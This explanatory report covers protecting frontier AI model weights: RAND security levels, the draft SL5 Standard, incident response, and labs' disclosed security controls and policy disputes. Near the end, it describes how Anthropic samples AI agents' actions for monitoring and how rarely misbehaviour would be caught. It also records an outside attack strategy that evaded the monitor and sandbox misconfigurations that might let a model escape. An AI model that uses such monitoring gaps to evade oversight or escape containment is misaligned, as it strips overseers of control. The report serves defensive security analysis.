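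The last row uses RAND's example of a hardware limit for SL4, which lets data equal to at most 5 percent of the model's size leave each year. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits are extremely useful or are ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The table supports the first view, at least for machines that don't serve the public. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also relies on a physical bandwidth limit, which is meant to prevent theft even when other measures fail.

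Mandiant's medians are only a rough guide to a lab's chances of catching an intruder before the weights are stolen. They may be too pessimistic, because they are measured from the first break-in and an intruder needs time to reach the weights. Copying terabytes is also more conspicuous than reading email, and Rinberg and colleagues note that a model server's normal traffic is largely predictable. But the medians may also be too optimistic, because they leave out undiscovered intrusions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so the medians can't be checked against known cases.

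### What a lab needs before the alert

#### Logs that an intruder can't switch off

An intruder with administrator rights can usually edit the logs on any machine he controls. Each machine should therefore send its log entries immediately to a separate server that accepts new entries but no changes. RAND calls for uneditable logs of sensitive actions from SL2. At SL4 it calls for hardware to enforce this, for example a one-way link to a separate network. The people who run the training cluster should not also run the log server, and agents should have no access to its settings. The server also needs to raise an alert when a machine stops sending entries, since an intruder may try to stop its logging.

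Network equipment needs the same treatment. Kutscher reports that espionage groups target routers and remote-access devices, which typically can't run the monitoring software that protects laptops and servers.

#### Enough history to see a slow campaign

Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, which would not have covered the start of the intrusion in more than half of Mandiant's espionage cases. A lab needs more than 13 months of logs to investigate a 400-day intrusion from its beginning.

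The most important logs take up little space, so a lab can keep them for many years. If the checkpoint store handles a million file reads a day and each log entry takes 500 bytes, a year of entries takes up about 183 gigabytes, less than a tenth of the space needed for one copy of the model. Records of users' conversations are harder to keep, because they are much larger and a lab may have promised its customers to delete them.

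#### Authority to stop serving

Since a cap on total traffic can't protect inference servers, the lab may have to take the service offline if an intruder is copying weights from them. At a gigabit a second, the intruder can copy 450 gigabytes an hour, more than a fifth of the model. Copying a compressed version of the whole model would take only 17 minutes.

Nelson and colleagues say that a response policy should name the roles with authority to disconnect or shut down systems, and that leadership may keep that authority for critical services. A lab that has to wake an executive before stopping a critical service will probably be too slow, so the engineer on call should be able to stop it and explain afterwards.

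If shutdown were fully automated, false alarms would cut off paying customers, so this seems unwise for the public service. It makes more sense on the research network, where a false alarm loses a few hours of work. In either case the lab should rehearse, perhaps by shutting down one region at a quiet hour. It may find that some servers keep running, or that nobody remembers how to restart the region safely.

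#### Vendors that have to report

A lab can't investigate an intrusion at a vendor without knowing about it. Kutscher describes attackers who break into software vendors, steal access keys and use them to enter customers' systems. Nelson and colleagues therefore want contracts to require suppliers to disclose incidents, vulnerabilities and threats. They also want contracts with service providers to specify who may act on the customer's behalf, for example by disconnecting a service.

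A useful contract for a lab would also set a deadline in hours, require the vendor to preserve its logs and name someone who answers the phone at night. The lab needs its own list of every key each vendor holds, so that it can revoke them all without waiting for the vendor.

#### Practice, including attempts to steal the model

In the simplest exercise, staff talk through an imagined incident like the one above. This takes an afternoon and shows whether people know whom to call, but not whether the monitoring works. To test the monitoring, RAND's SL4 includes both automated and manual attempts to steal the lab's own weights.

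These attempts give the lab its own detection times, which are better evidence than Mandiant's medians, but it needs many attempts. If the security team catches 20 out of 20 independent attempts, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent (at 95 percent confidence). Real intruders will also try methods that the testers didn't think of.

Exercises should include the AI tools that responders plan to use. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse an intrusion in July 2026 with commercial models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack code. They had to switch to an open model on their own machines. A lab's own models may refuse for the same reason, so the lab should have a version approved for this work ready.

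The lab also has to look for intruders who have triggered no alert. The Frontier Model Forum recommends compromise assessments, in which independent reviewers search for signs that somebody is already inside. A decoy, such as a fake copy of the weights that no employee has a reason to open, can also help. RAND includes decoys at SL3 but reports that many experts consider them ineffective.

### What outsiders could look for

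Outsiders can start by looking for numbers in what a lab says about its incident response. The Frontier Model Forum tells developers to test their response procedures regularly but does not say how often, so a lab that only repeats this advice tells the public very little. If a lab says that it keeps access logs for 18 months and practises a full shutdown twice a year, an auditor can check both statements.

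After an incident, the most useful evidence of how well a lab handles intrusions is a dated account of when the intruder got in, when somebody noticed and when the lab cut off the intruder's access. The account should also include whether the lab or an outsider noticed first. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, victims found the first evidence themselves 52 percent of the time. A lab that repeatedly learns of intrusions from outsiders probably has weak monitoring, however quickly it responds.

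An auditor with access to the lab could run more direct tests. The auditor could ask for the checkpoint store's log from a random day 13 months ago, and have an administrator try to delete an entry. The auditor could also call the emergency number at three in the morning and time how long it takes to reach somebody who is allowed to stop the service. The lab could publish the results without giving an attacker much help.

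## What defence against state attackers adds

Most of the controls described so far would be familiar to the security team at a large bank or cloud company. They depend on the lab's operating systems, chips and suppliers being mostly what they appear to be. A state can undermine all of these. It can hoard software flaws that nobody else knows about, tamper with hardware on its way to a data centre, and recruit or plant an employee.

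Ordinary good practice therefore ends somewhere between SL3, which covers criminals and insiders, and SL4, which covers routine operations by leading intelligence services. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the limit in the same place for research know-how. They think defence contractors and other regulated companies already maintain measures like those at the third level, and they call anything above that level "a fundamentally different mode of operation".

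### From SL3 to SL5

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists benchmark measures for each security level, and the table gives the main ones. The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL5 needs everything in all three columns.

| Area | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing weights | Central storage on dedicated machines | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on outgoing data | A completely isolated network |
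| Using weights | Interfaces that make copying hard; approval by several people | Confidential computing; special hardware for all external interfaces | Very few connections to the isolated network; constant response times, which give nothing away |
| Buildings | Constant guards or locks; sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | More guards; no personal devices near the machines | Supervision of everyone who enters; advanced defences against side channels |
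| People | Insider threat programme | Occasional integrity tests; vetting of investors | Personal protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material |
| Suppliers | Software inventory; suppliers as secure as the lab | Source-code audits of hardware; only approved programs may run | Software and hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |
| Testing | Elite outside team with access to designs and code | Trial thefts of the weights; testers who know how intelligence agencies work | Active search for zero-days |
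| Outside standard | NIST SP 800-171, for contractors holding sensitive government data | FedRAMP High, for sensitive but unclassified cloud systems | Equivalent of US top-secret intelligence protection |
| Independent layers | Two | Four | Eight |

At SL3, the lab mainly reduces the number of ways an attacker can get in. RAND tells it to assume that the attacker is an employee, has a zero-day, or has studied the system for longer than its developers. The lab can't find every flaw, so it limits how many people and programs can reach the weights. Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Narrow interfaces to the weights ease this disagreement.

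At SL4, the lab stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. For example, an intruder who takes over a machine can disable its software limit on outgoing data, but can't send more data through a link than it can physically carry. RAND warns that this approach may change how companies set up data centres. RAND also wants the remaining points of attack to be few enough for people to check thoroughly, often by hand, which reduces productivity much more than the earlier levels do.

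SL5 adds isolation from the outside world. Even staff with approved access should be unable to take large amounts of data out of the room. Security also takes priority over keeping the system running, so engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. RAND makes an exception for production use, because a model that serves the public can't be completely isolated. For such models, it recommends developing tamper-resistant modules for machine learning, like those that protect banks' cryptographic keys.

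The number of layers doubles at each level but, as with two-party authorization, the extra layers help only if the layers don't share a cause of failure. Suppose each layer fails 20 percent of the time against a certain attacker (an invented figure). If the failures are independent, the attacker gets through two layers 4 percent of the time, four layers 0.16 percent, and eight almost never. If there is also a 1 percent chance that one cause, such as a compromised chip, defeats every layer at once, the attacker gets through four layers 1.16 percent of the time and eight layers 1.0 percent. The last four layers add almost no protection unless the lab also removes the shared cause, which is a good reason for SL5's strict limits on suppliers.

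### The SL5 Standard

RAND's lists don't specify most of the engineering. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, published a first draft of a specification, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a year later. About 100 specialists from labs, government and data-centre companies work on its technical side. The draft's acknowledged contributors include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, though contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

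The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Its main use case is a lab close to fully automating its AI research, which would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access and could therefore afford to take the model off the internet. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, SL5 will by default probably arrive after automated research.

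The standard has 43 controls in 10 of the families in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. Each entry repeats NIST's text, then fills in blanks that NIST leaves to the organisation or adds guidance for AI. Nearly half of the controls fall into two families, communications protection and supply chain. Many ordinary controls are missing because this version covers only measures that take years to prepare, which mostly concern facilities, hardware and the workforce:

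- The machines need rooms built to an applicable subset of the US rules for handling intelligence secrets, with an unbroken enclosure, generally no windows, and shielding against radio signals.
- Chip makers have to design security features into a chip before production starts, so a lab that waits until the chip is on sale is too late to ask for them.
- A lab needs time to vet its staff, and may need new legal arrangements with the government to do it well enough.

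The design has two zones. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network and can span several sites. It contains Weight Enclaves, which hold the protected models and the machines that need direct access to their weights. Each enclave must fit in a single facility. The following three controls show how this would change daily work.

#### SC-7(10): a physical limit on outgoing data

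NIST's version of this control requires an organisation to prevent data theft and test its defences, but does not specify how. The SL5 version calls for hardware that limits how much data can leave a Weight Enclave.

The draft doesn't specify the size of the cap, but we can estimate it using the two-terabyte model from earlier sections. Compressed sixteenfold, a copy of that model would be 125 gigabytes. If a cautious lab wanted it to take ten years for that copy to leave, the cap would be about 3.2 kilobits a second, or roughly 100 tokens of text a second. Three AI agents writing 40 tokens a second each would exceed it.

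The standard therefore suggests removing the model's working notes before an answer leaves the enclave, or releasing only a plan for less capable models to carry out. The control depends on the model being much larger than the output people need from it, so a lab where this isn't true needs other controls.

Training across several sites would be much harder. At this rate, sending an update the size of the whole model would take about 160 years. The task force's speculative alternative is to carry updates between sites once a day on encrypted drives.

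#### AC-3(2): dual authorization

The standard requires two-party authorization, mainly for actions that involve protected models or their encryption keys. At least one of the two must be a custodian with SenL-5, the highest of the standard's five staff clearances. These custodians go through interviews and reference checks, and the company screens them again every 13 months. Only they may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorized people must be there at all times.

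The standard names split-knowledge cryptography as one way to enforce the rule. In a simple version, the system gives one person a random number as long as the key and gives a second person the difference between the key and that number. Each share alone reveals nothing about the key, but together they restore it. An administrator may be able to remove the requirement for a second person in ordinary approval software, but split knowledge has no such setting to change, because one share can't decrypt anything.

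#### CM-7(5): only approved code

Inside a Weight Enclave, machines run only programs that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed. The standard also bans interactive coding there. Today, a researcher studying a model's internals might type a command, look at the result and type another. In an enclave, the researcher would have to submit a finished program and wait for approval. Experiments designed by AI models would run on confined machines outside the enclave, where the rules are looser.

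Approving each program separately may not be enough, because an attacker could run several individually harmless operations in an order that leaks data. A related control therefore requires protection against such combinations. The chip's firmware could, for example, enforce an approved sequence of operations, but the task force doesn't know whether this is feasible for normal AI work.

The task force also doesn't know whether a private company can vet staff well enough, or whether encrypted long-distance links between sites can withstand attacks by the most capable states. No reliable method exists for finding poisoned material in outside data, so the standard requires labs to isolate and screen the data and to fund more research. A company's own security chief would certify its facilities, which is much weaker evidence than a government inspection. MATS, a research programme, reports that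 the team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier labs.

### Protecting ideas as well as weights

A bandwidth cap designed to prevent the theft of model weights does not protect ideas, because two pages of notes take up about five kilobytes and would pass through the 3.2-kilobit-per-second link in 13 seconds.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this know-how "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques and designs that make AI systems better or cheaper. From 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Some of the most valuable ideas are also the smallest, and participants in the study's workshop thought that something like the attention mechanism, the core of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. The 20 experts in the study worried most about human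 sources, including employees who reveal information in casual conversation or conference talks.

The main defence is compartmentalization, dividing secrets into groups and giving each employee access to as few groups as possible. At the second of five security levels, teams informally share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. The third level adds formal compartments with code names and monitored information flows. At the fourth, encryption and the operating system keep compartments apart, so a planted employee should be able to steal from only one. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

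This is hard to reconcile with research, since people often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The measures also affect employees' private lives. The fourth level includes strict rules on foreign travel and a duty to report certain relationships, and the fifth includes living quarters on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a lab might reasonably aim for the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its ideas. That seems a sensible compromise for many labs, although stolen weights can reveal some of the ideas behind them.

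Experts with ordinary cybersecurity backgrounds questioned whether soundproofed and radio-shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential against states. The experts also disagreed about whether protecting the secrets justified the loss of productivity, though both sides accepted that the loss would be large and that the threat was real.

### Is it worth building?

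#### The case for a national effort

Some people want the US government to start work on this defence now. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal published by the think tank IFP, argues that companies will underinvest in security even if they act rationally. If a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security also loses ground to rivals that don't. Since the necessary facilities and hardware take years to develop, a government that waits for a crisis will be too late.

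Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, proposes that the government start with small pilot sites that would run models but not do the initial large-scale training. Full-scale facilities would follow at a cost of "tens of billions". The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it does its national laboratories. Intelligence agencies would attack important AI systems every three months to test them. Nevo says that developing these tools wouldn't in itself slow AI progress, since nobody would have to use them until they were needed.

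The most serious objection is that governments' usual methods fit AI labs badly. Thiergart (2025) makes this case in *Security*, even though she co-leads the SL5 Task Force. She thinks official clearances take too long, extreme compartmentalization would reduce productivity too much, and few leading engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. Tens of billions would be poorly spent on a secure facility if the best researchers refused to work there. Labs also employ many foreign citizens whom they can't easily replace.

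Nevo's pilots are a partial answer, because they would reveal such problems cheaply. So the case for starting pilots and chip design now is much stronger than the case for full-scale construction. Thiergart herself wants to adapt government methods where possible and invent new ones where necessary.

#### Whether a top state can be kept out

A more basic objection, held by some of RAND's experts, is that no protection will work. If people use a file every day, it has to be readable somewhere, and a state with a billion dollars and several years can look for the one chip, technician or supplier that lets it in. Organisations also tend to weaken strict rules that get in the way. A lab might begin with a fully isolated network, allow one connection for maintenance, and still call the network isolated.

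Supporters of SL5 can accept much of this, because RAND never defined SL5 as perfect protection. A model also loses value as newer ones overtake it, so the defence doesn't have to last forever. If a state has a 5 percent chance of stealing the model each month (again an invented figure), its chance of succeeding is 71 percent within two years but only 26 percent within six months. Thiergart likewise argues that labs can at least make attacks much more expensive.

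The objection is strongest for models that serve the public. RAND exempts production use from full isolation, the SL5 Standard allows no public-facing machines on its network, and Thiergart asked in 2025 whether a lab at SL5 could keep running its models for users. The objection is much less convincing for an unreleased model that a small staff uses on an isolated network.

#### The cost of going first

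A company may accept all this and still refuse to act alone. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, argues that ruling out dangerous theft would require SL5, but that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt it on its own. Doing so would slow the company down, and less careful rivals would take the lead.

Neither RAND nor the task force estimates how much the measures would slow the lab down, which strongly affects how long it could keep a lead. If the measures cut research speed by 10 percent, the lab would lose about five weeks a year to an otherwise equally fast rival, and a six-month lead would last five years. If the measures cut research speed by half, the same lead would last one year.

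The post also quotes clauses from 2025 safety policies that allowed for this concern. OpenAI and Anthropic reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a rival went ahead without comparable ones, and Google DeepMind said that whether it adopted its own measures might depend on what others did. OpenAI's conditions included publicly acknowledging the change and staying more protective than the rival.

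But a lab with weak security may lose its lead anyway. The post itself points out that if thieves can immediately take a model that greatly speeds up AI research, its developer can't slow down for safety without the risk of being overtaken. Theft from the leading lab also does harm even if its rivals guard their own models badly. And if every company waits for the others to improve their security, none will. The post suggests that a lab unwilling to build full defences against state attackers should be clearly more secure than its rivals, prepare to demonstrate it, say publicly that competition is making security worse, and try to reach an agreement.

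*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, proposes a cheaper first step. Labs would jointly commit to stronger protection for the riskiest models they use internally, including unreleased models and versions without safety training. This protection would be enough to stop at least routine state operations. The essay also recommends that labs ask staff which controls they would accept, and draw on their large amounts of capital to fund security research. A $50 billion facility would equal about 6 percent of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in its March 2026 funding round.

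The plan works better for an unreleased model that is more capable than the public ones, because strong protection keeps that extra capability from a thief. It achieves less for a version of a public model without safety training, because a thief could steal the less protected public version and remove its safety training. But researchers may use the most capable internal models more than any others, and the delays would then slow the work a lab most wants to speed up.

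#### Open-weight models a few months behind

The last objection is that theft may not matter much. If open-weight models, which anyone can download, match the best closed ones six months later, a thief gains only six months, and a state that can train its own models may gain less. On this view, labs would be spending a great deal to protect a short lead.

The lead may be more valuable than it sounds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power behind frontier models grows about threefold each year from better algorithms and about fivefold from larger training runs. Together, these multiply it by about 15 a year, or nearly four in six months. Comparisons with released models can also understate the lead, because labs may have stronger unreleased models.

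Thiergart's main reply is that if two countries are level just as AI begins to automate AI research, each has a strong reason to sabotage the other's models, training data or machines, because a few lost weeks might be decisive. A rival with an equally good model gains nothing from stealing a copy but could gain a lot by secretly making the other side's model worse. She adds that other states with strong hacking abilities may still want to attack, even if China has caught up.

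If open-weight models stay close behind a lab's own models, the lab would have less reason to build bandwidth caps, which mainly prevent the copying of model weights. It would still need signed code, trusted suppliers and careful checks on training data, because these also protect against sabotage.

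## What developers disclose about their own security

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it could not reliably stop sophisticated insiders, or states that can chain together new zero-days, from stealing its models. It added that no frontier developer could yet stop them, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document. Developers' disclosures are therefore mostly evidence about the ordinary controls that stop criminals and less privileged employees.

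A frontier safety framework sets out what a company plans to do as its models become more capable, while a risk report or an engineering post describes what the company has done so far. Readers can easily mistake a control promised in a framework for one that already works.

### Promises and working controls at eight companies

In June 2024, OpenAI published *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, an unusually detailed engineering account of its security. Its research clusters ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A service called AccessManager gave employees temporary access to sensitive resources, and access to the storage for research weights needed approval from more than one person. The clusters could send traffic only to internet addresses on an approved list. Riskier jobs ran inside gVisor, software that adds a layer between a container and the machine's operating system.

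OpenAI's later documents are less specific. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires security controls for models with dangerous capabilities, but describes them mostly in broad categories such as access management and supply chain security. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had moved some of its technology to offline machines, added fingerprint checks at office doors and blocked unapproved internet connections. OpenAI has not published a similarly detailed account itself. The 2024 post is also becoming outdated, because it describes an environment built on one company's cloud and OpenAI has since added many outside GPU providers.

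Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matches dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels. It recommends SL2 for several of them, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly accelerate or automate AI research. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in February 2025, and xAI published its Risk Management Framework that August. DeepSeek had not published a framework by the end of 2025, although it was one of 17 Chinese companies that signed general safety commitments in December 2024.

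| Company and document | Described as in place | Planned, or promised for more dangerous models | Not stated there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: risk report (February 2026), roadmap (October 2026) | A second approver for access to weights; bandwidth limits; separate network segments; hardware login keys | Inference in isolated environments; stronger data-centre security | The size of the bandwidth limit; how many people have access |
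| OpenAI: infrastructure post (June 2024) | Several approvers for access to weights; outgoing traffic only to listed addresses; extra isolation for risky jobs | Weights that only authorized GPUs can decrypt, an idea OpenAI put forward in a separate post that May | How many people have access |
| Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | No specific controls | Security in line with SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's capabilities | Which controls protect Gemini's weights |
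| Meta: Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | No specific controls | Access only for a core research team or a few experts, with protection against theft | What that protection consists of |
| xAI: Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Security good enough to stop a motivated non-state thief | Nothing specific | Which controls achieve this |
| Microsoft: Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | General company security practices | Encrypted weights and restricted access for high-risk models; tamper-resistant workstations and physical bandwidth limits for critical ones | When the measures for critical models will be ready |
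| Amazon: Frontier Model Safety Framework (February 2025) | Isolated networks; servers designed to keep Amazon's own operators out; keys in secure hardware; detailed logs | Further safeguards for models that cross a danger threshold | How much data can leave |
| DeepSeek: no framework by the end of 2025 | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | How it protects models before release |

Several of these documents predate the disclosure laws discussed below, so the table shows what each company put in a particular document and is not a ranking.

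Google pioneered much of modern zero-trust practice and has run huge fleets of machines for decades, so it very probably protects Gemini with many controls that its framework doesn't mention. But the framework gives outsiders nothing to check. xAI claims that a motivated criminal couldn't steal its model, but its document doesn't name the controls that would prevent the theft. An auditor can test whether access to weights requires two approvals far more easily than whether every motivated criminal would fail.

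DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so theft of a released model hardly matters. It still needs to protect unreleased checkpoints and make sure the files people download contain the weights it trained.

### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic discloses more than the others, so readers can follow its claims over time. Early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety framework, listed controls that each security tier required. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, calls those lists "overly rigid" and says the company has dropped some of them. Anthropic kept the name ASL-3 for its stronger tier of safeguards and listed ten notable controls instead. The right-hand column shows what a security engineer would still want to know about each.

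| Control | Anthropic's description | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Egress bandwidth limits | Slow down large transfers out of sensitive environments | How fast data can still leave |
| Two-party authorization | A second employee approves access to weights and other sensitive resources | How many people can approve |
| Software allowlist | Employee devices run only approved programs | Whether servers have the same restriction |
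| Hardware security keys | Logins resist fake login pages | Whether vendors must use them too |
| Device authorization | Only approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems that hold weights | How cloud providers' staff connect |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Nobody can write weights to storage outside the security perimeter | How much lies inside the perimeter |
| Short sessions | Privileged cloud identities log in again every hour | Whether automated accounts do as well |
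| Network segmentation | Separates environments by sensitivity | How many machines share a segment with the weights |
| Central monitoring | Collects logs and flags anomalies automatically | How long the logs last, and how quickly anyone responds |
| Network source policies | Reject sensitive operations from unapproved locations, even with valid credentials | How many exceptions exist |

The hourly login is the only control described with a number. Anthropic had already described nearly all of the controls when it activated ASL-3 in May 2025, as part of what it said were more than 100 new ones. It also mentioned decoys and signed builds, and it required outside hosts of its models to have equivalent protections, including multi-party code review and insider threat measures. At that time, 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles, just above the bottom of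 the 5 to 10 percent range it had anticipated in its policy.

The list barely changed during 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April alongside an assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, repeats the same ten controls in the same words. Anthropic also said it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think these errors posed significant risks with Mythos Preview, but said its standard of rigour wouldn't be enough for more capable models. It also acknowledged that its sandboxes were sometimes misconfigured in ways that might let a model as capable as Mythos Preview escape.

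According to rud.is, the August report lists the ten controls again, but Anthropic has now redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. In the February list, only the entry on two-party authorization noted a redaction. Readers can't tell whether the new redactions hide known weaknesses or just technical details that would help an attacker.

The August report adds useful numbers on how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. One monitor reads all the extended reasoning from common agent programs. Another reads 25 percent of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of other internal traffic that involves tools. If an agent misbehaves in 100 separate exchanges in that last category, and the monitor samples each one independently, the chance that it reads at least one is about 18 percent (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰).

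A monitor can read an exchange and still miss an attack. In tests that Anthropic reported in April, people from METR, an outside evaluator, devised one attack strategy that the monitor almost never caught, though it caught most of the other attacks in the same exercise. Software companies rarely publish such a clear failure, and readers learn more about the monitor from it than from a general assurance that monitoring exists.

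#### What Anthropic still plans to do

Anthropic keeps its plans in a separate roadmap. As of October 2026, it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of key security improvements by July 2027. It added the physical security of data centres to that goal because it is building more of its own. It also aims to have central records of all critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

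The more ambitious projects have progressed unevenly. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of earlier versions of the roadmap, shows that in February 2026 the company was considering security ideas including a small research environment under extreme security, a study of confidential computing for the whole life of a model, and AI-assisted security tools. In April it had two projects under way, the secure research environment and a way to prove that an answer came from a particular set of weights, which would reveal whether an intruder had swapped or altered the model.

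In May, Anthropic postponed the first stage of the research environment from mid-May to the end of September to free staff for more urgent security work. It also said early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much the restrictions would slow people down, and it planned to run inference systems in isolation "in the near future". It had done little on the corresponding physical security. The second project produced a working prototype, and Anthropic now signs all its internal token traffic, which has already revealed one harmless fault.

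*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic calls the roadmap's goals "no hard commitments", although it says that missing them would reflect poorly on the company. The public archive of changed dates at least lets outsiders see when a goal is delayed.

### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is meant to protect model weights against most attackers. According to the company's February report, it does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as those who have standing access to the systems that handle weights or can request temporary access.

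By that definition, "sophisticated" describes an employee's permissions rather than their skill. A researcher with no interest in computer security is a sophisticated insider if they may ask to load a checkpoint, while a skilled hacker in the sales department is a basic one. Under ASL-3, Anthropic therefore promises protection against basic insiders, the employees who would find theft hardest. Sophisticated insiders still face controls such as two-party authorization, but Anthropic doesn't claim that these would stop them.

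Despite the shared number, ASL-3 is not RAND's SL3, because Anthropic claims protection against only some of the insiders that SL3 covers.

The exclusion originally covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, widened it to all sophisticated insiders. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic called this a "minor revision" to a footnote. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 eight days after the change took effect.

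Critics argued that a company shouldn't lower a requirement just before having to meet it, and that the change suggested Anthropic couldn't meet the old one. Public information doesn't establish whether it could. Anthropic might have had temporary measures that met the old standard but were too costly to keep, or it might have found a problem in a late review and contained it some other way.

The stronger objection is that a lab that can't stop a researcher from stealing the weights may not stop a criminal gang with that researcher's login, which ASL-3 is still meant to protect against. Controls such as device authorization and network source policies can block the use of a stolen login from an outside machine, but they do less against malware on the researcher's own laptop. Critics also pointed out that employees often judge security by asking how they would steal the weights. Once the policy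 no longer covers theft by most technical staff, that test doesn't show whether the company is keeping its promise.

Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the danger at this tier was mainly that amateurs might use a model to build biological or chemical weapons, and that theft by insiders was a small part of that risk. The argument is reasonable if the threat is a lone terrorist with no accomplice at the company. It is weaker for models that can speed up AI research, because states and rival companies have much better reasons to steal them.

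### Do a cloud provider's staff count as insiders?

The wider exclusion led to a second dispute in November 2025, after Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host its models. An outside critic argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, because Anthropic had promised in that policy to protect against corporate espionage teams. The critic said Claude's weights were running in ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a senior executive at one of those companies could order a team to extract them, since people with unlimited physical access to a server can usually read its memory.

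The critic thought such a theft was unlikely. He estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He objected that the policy named classes of attacker without making an exception for those that owned the machines.

Anthropic's deputy security chief replied that ASL-3 protections covered every environment where its models ran, with no exceptions for cloud providers. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners. A second employee said the scenario was out of scope because of the May change. He argued that "insider" naturally covers anyone with authorized access, including people at partner companies, and cited the definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

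The critic answered that every outsider he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the broad reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he had expected 50 to 100. The employee replied that by "sophisticated insiders" he had meant people authorized to access the weights themselves, and that he didn't know why the policy referred to access to the *systems* that process them. He doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had such authorization.

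That clarification brought most data-centre staff back into scope, because they have physical access to the machines but no authorized access to the weights. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them too, though he said the decision wasn't his and he didn't know all the details.

The dispute then turned on whether physical access is enough. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee, however senior, can log in to a customer's machine, and that the security company NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps in this claim. The critic replied that attacks by people who can handle the hardware have a long history. Both are partly right. A technician can't simply copy a file from a Nitro server, but the interposer attacks on other companies' processors show that protection against logins can fail to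 stop someone who has a circuit board and an hour alone with the machine.

Anthropic could have ended the argument with one sentence specifying whose employees its definition of a sophisticated insider covers. The employee said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. The risk report of February 2026, published three months later, uses the same definition without that clarification, so a customer or regulator still can't tell from it what Anthropic promises under ASL-3 about the people who run the data centres.

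### The spring 2026 hardening effort

Six weeks after publishing the February list, Anthropic decided that its defences were falling behind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) gives three reasons. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company used AI agents on a scale that its access controls and monitoring were not built for. It was also adding infrastructure faster than a security team of fixed size could protect it.

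From early April, Anthropic prioritized security over other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

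The results read like a list of the basic controls described earlier in this reference, and each one suggests something about what came before:

- Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Some accounts therefore had such access in early 2026, although in October 2024 the company had planned to remove persistent, high-privilege access to weights. (The accounts may mostly have reached customer data.)
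- It set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Before that, at least some clusters must have allowed connections that nobody had specifically approved.
- It required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating, so some had presumably trusted any request from the right part of the network.
- It retired old configurations and shared services, tightened the isolation of workloads and extended monitoring on individual machines.

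OpenAI described blocking outgoing traffic by default in its research environment almost two years earlier. Its post was about one environment, so it doesn't show that the rule applied everywhere or prove that OpenAI was more secure. Anthropic's clusters also had some protection before April, as bandwidth limits had been in place since May 2025.

All of this is consistent with the February list, which did not include default blocking or identity checks between services. All ten listed controls could have been working while basic gaps remained.

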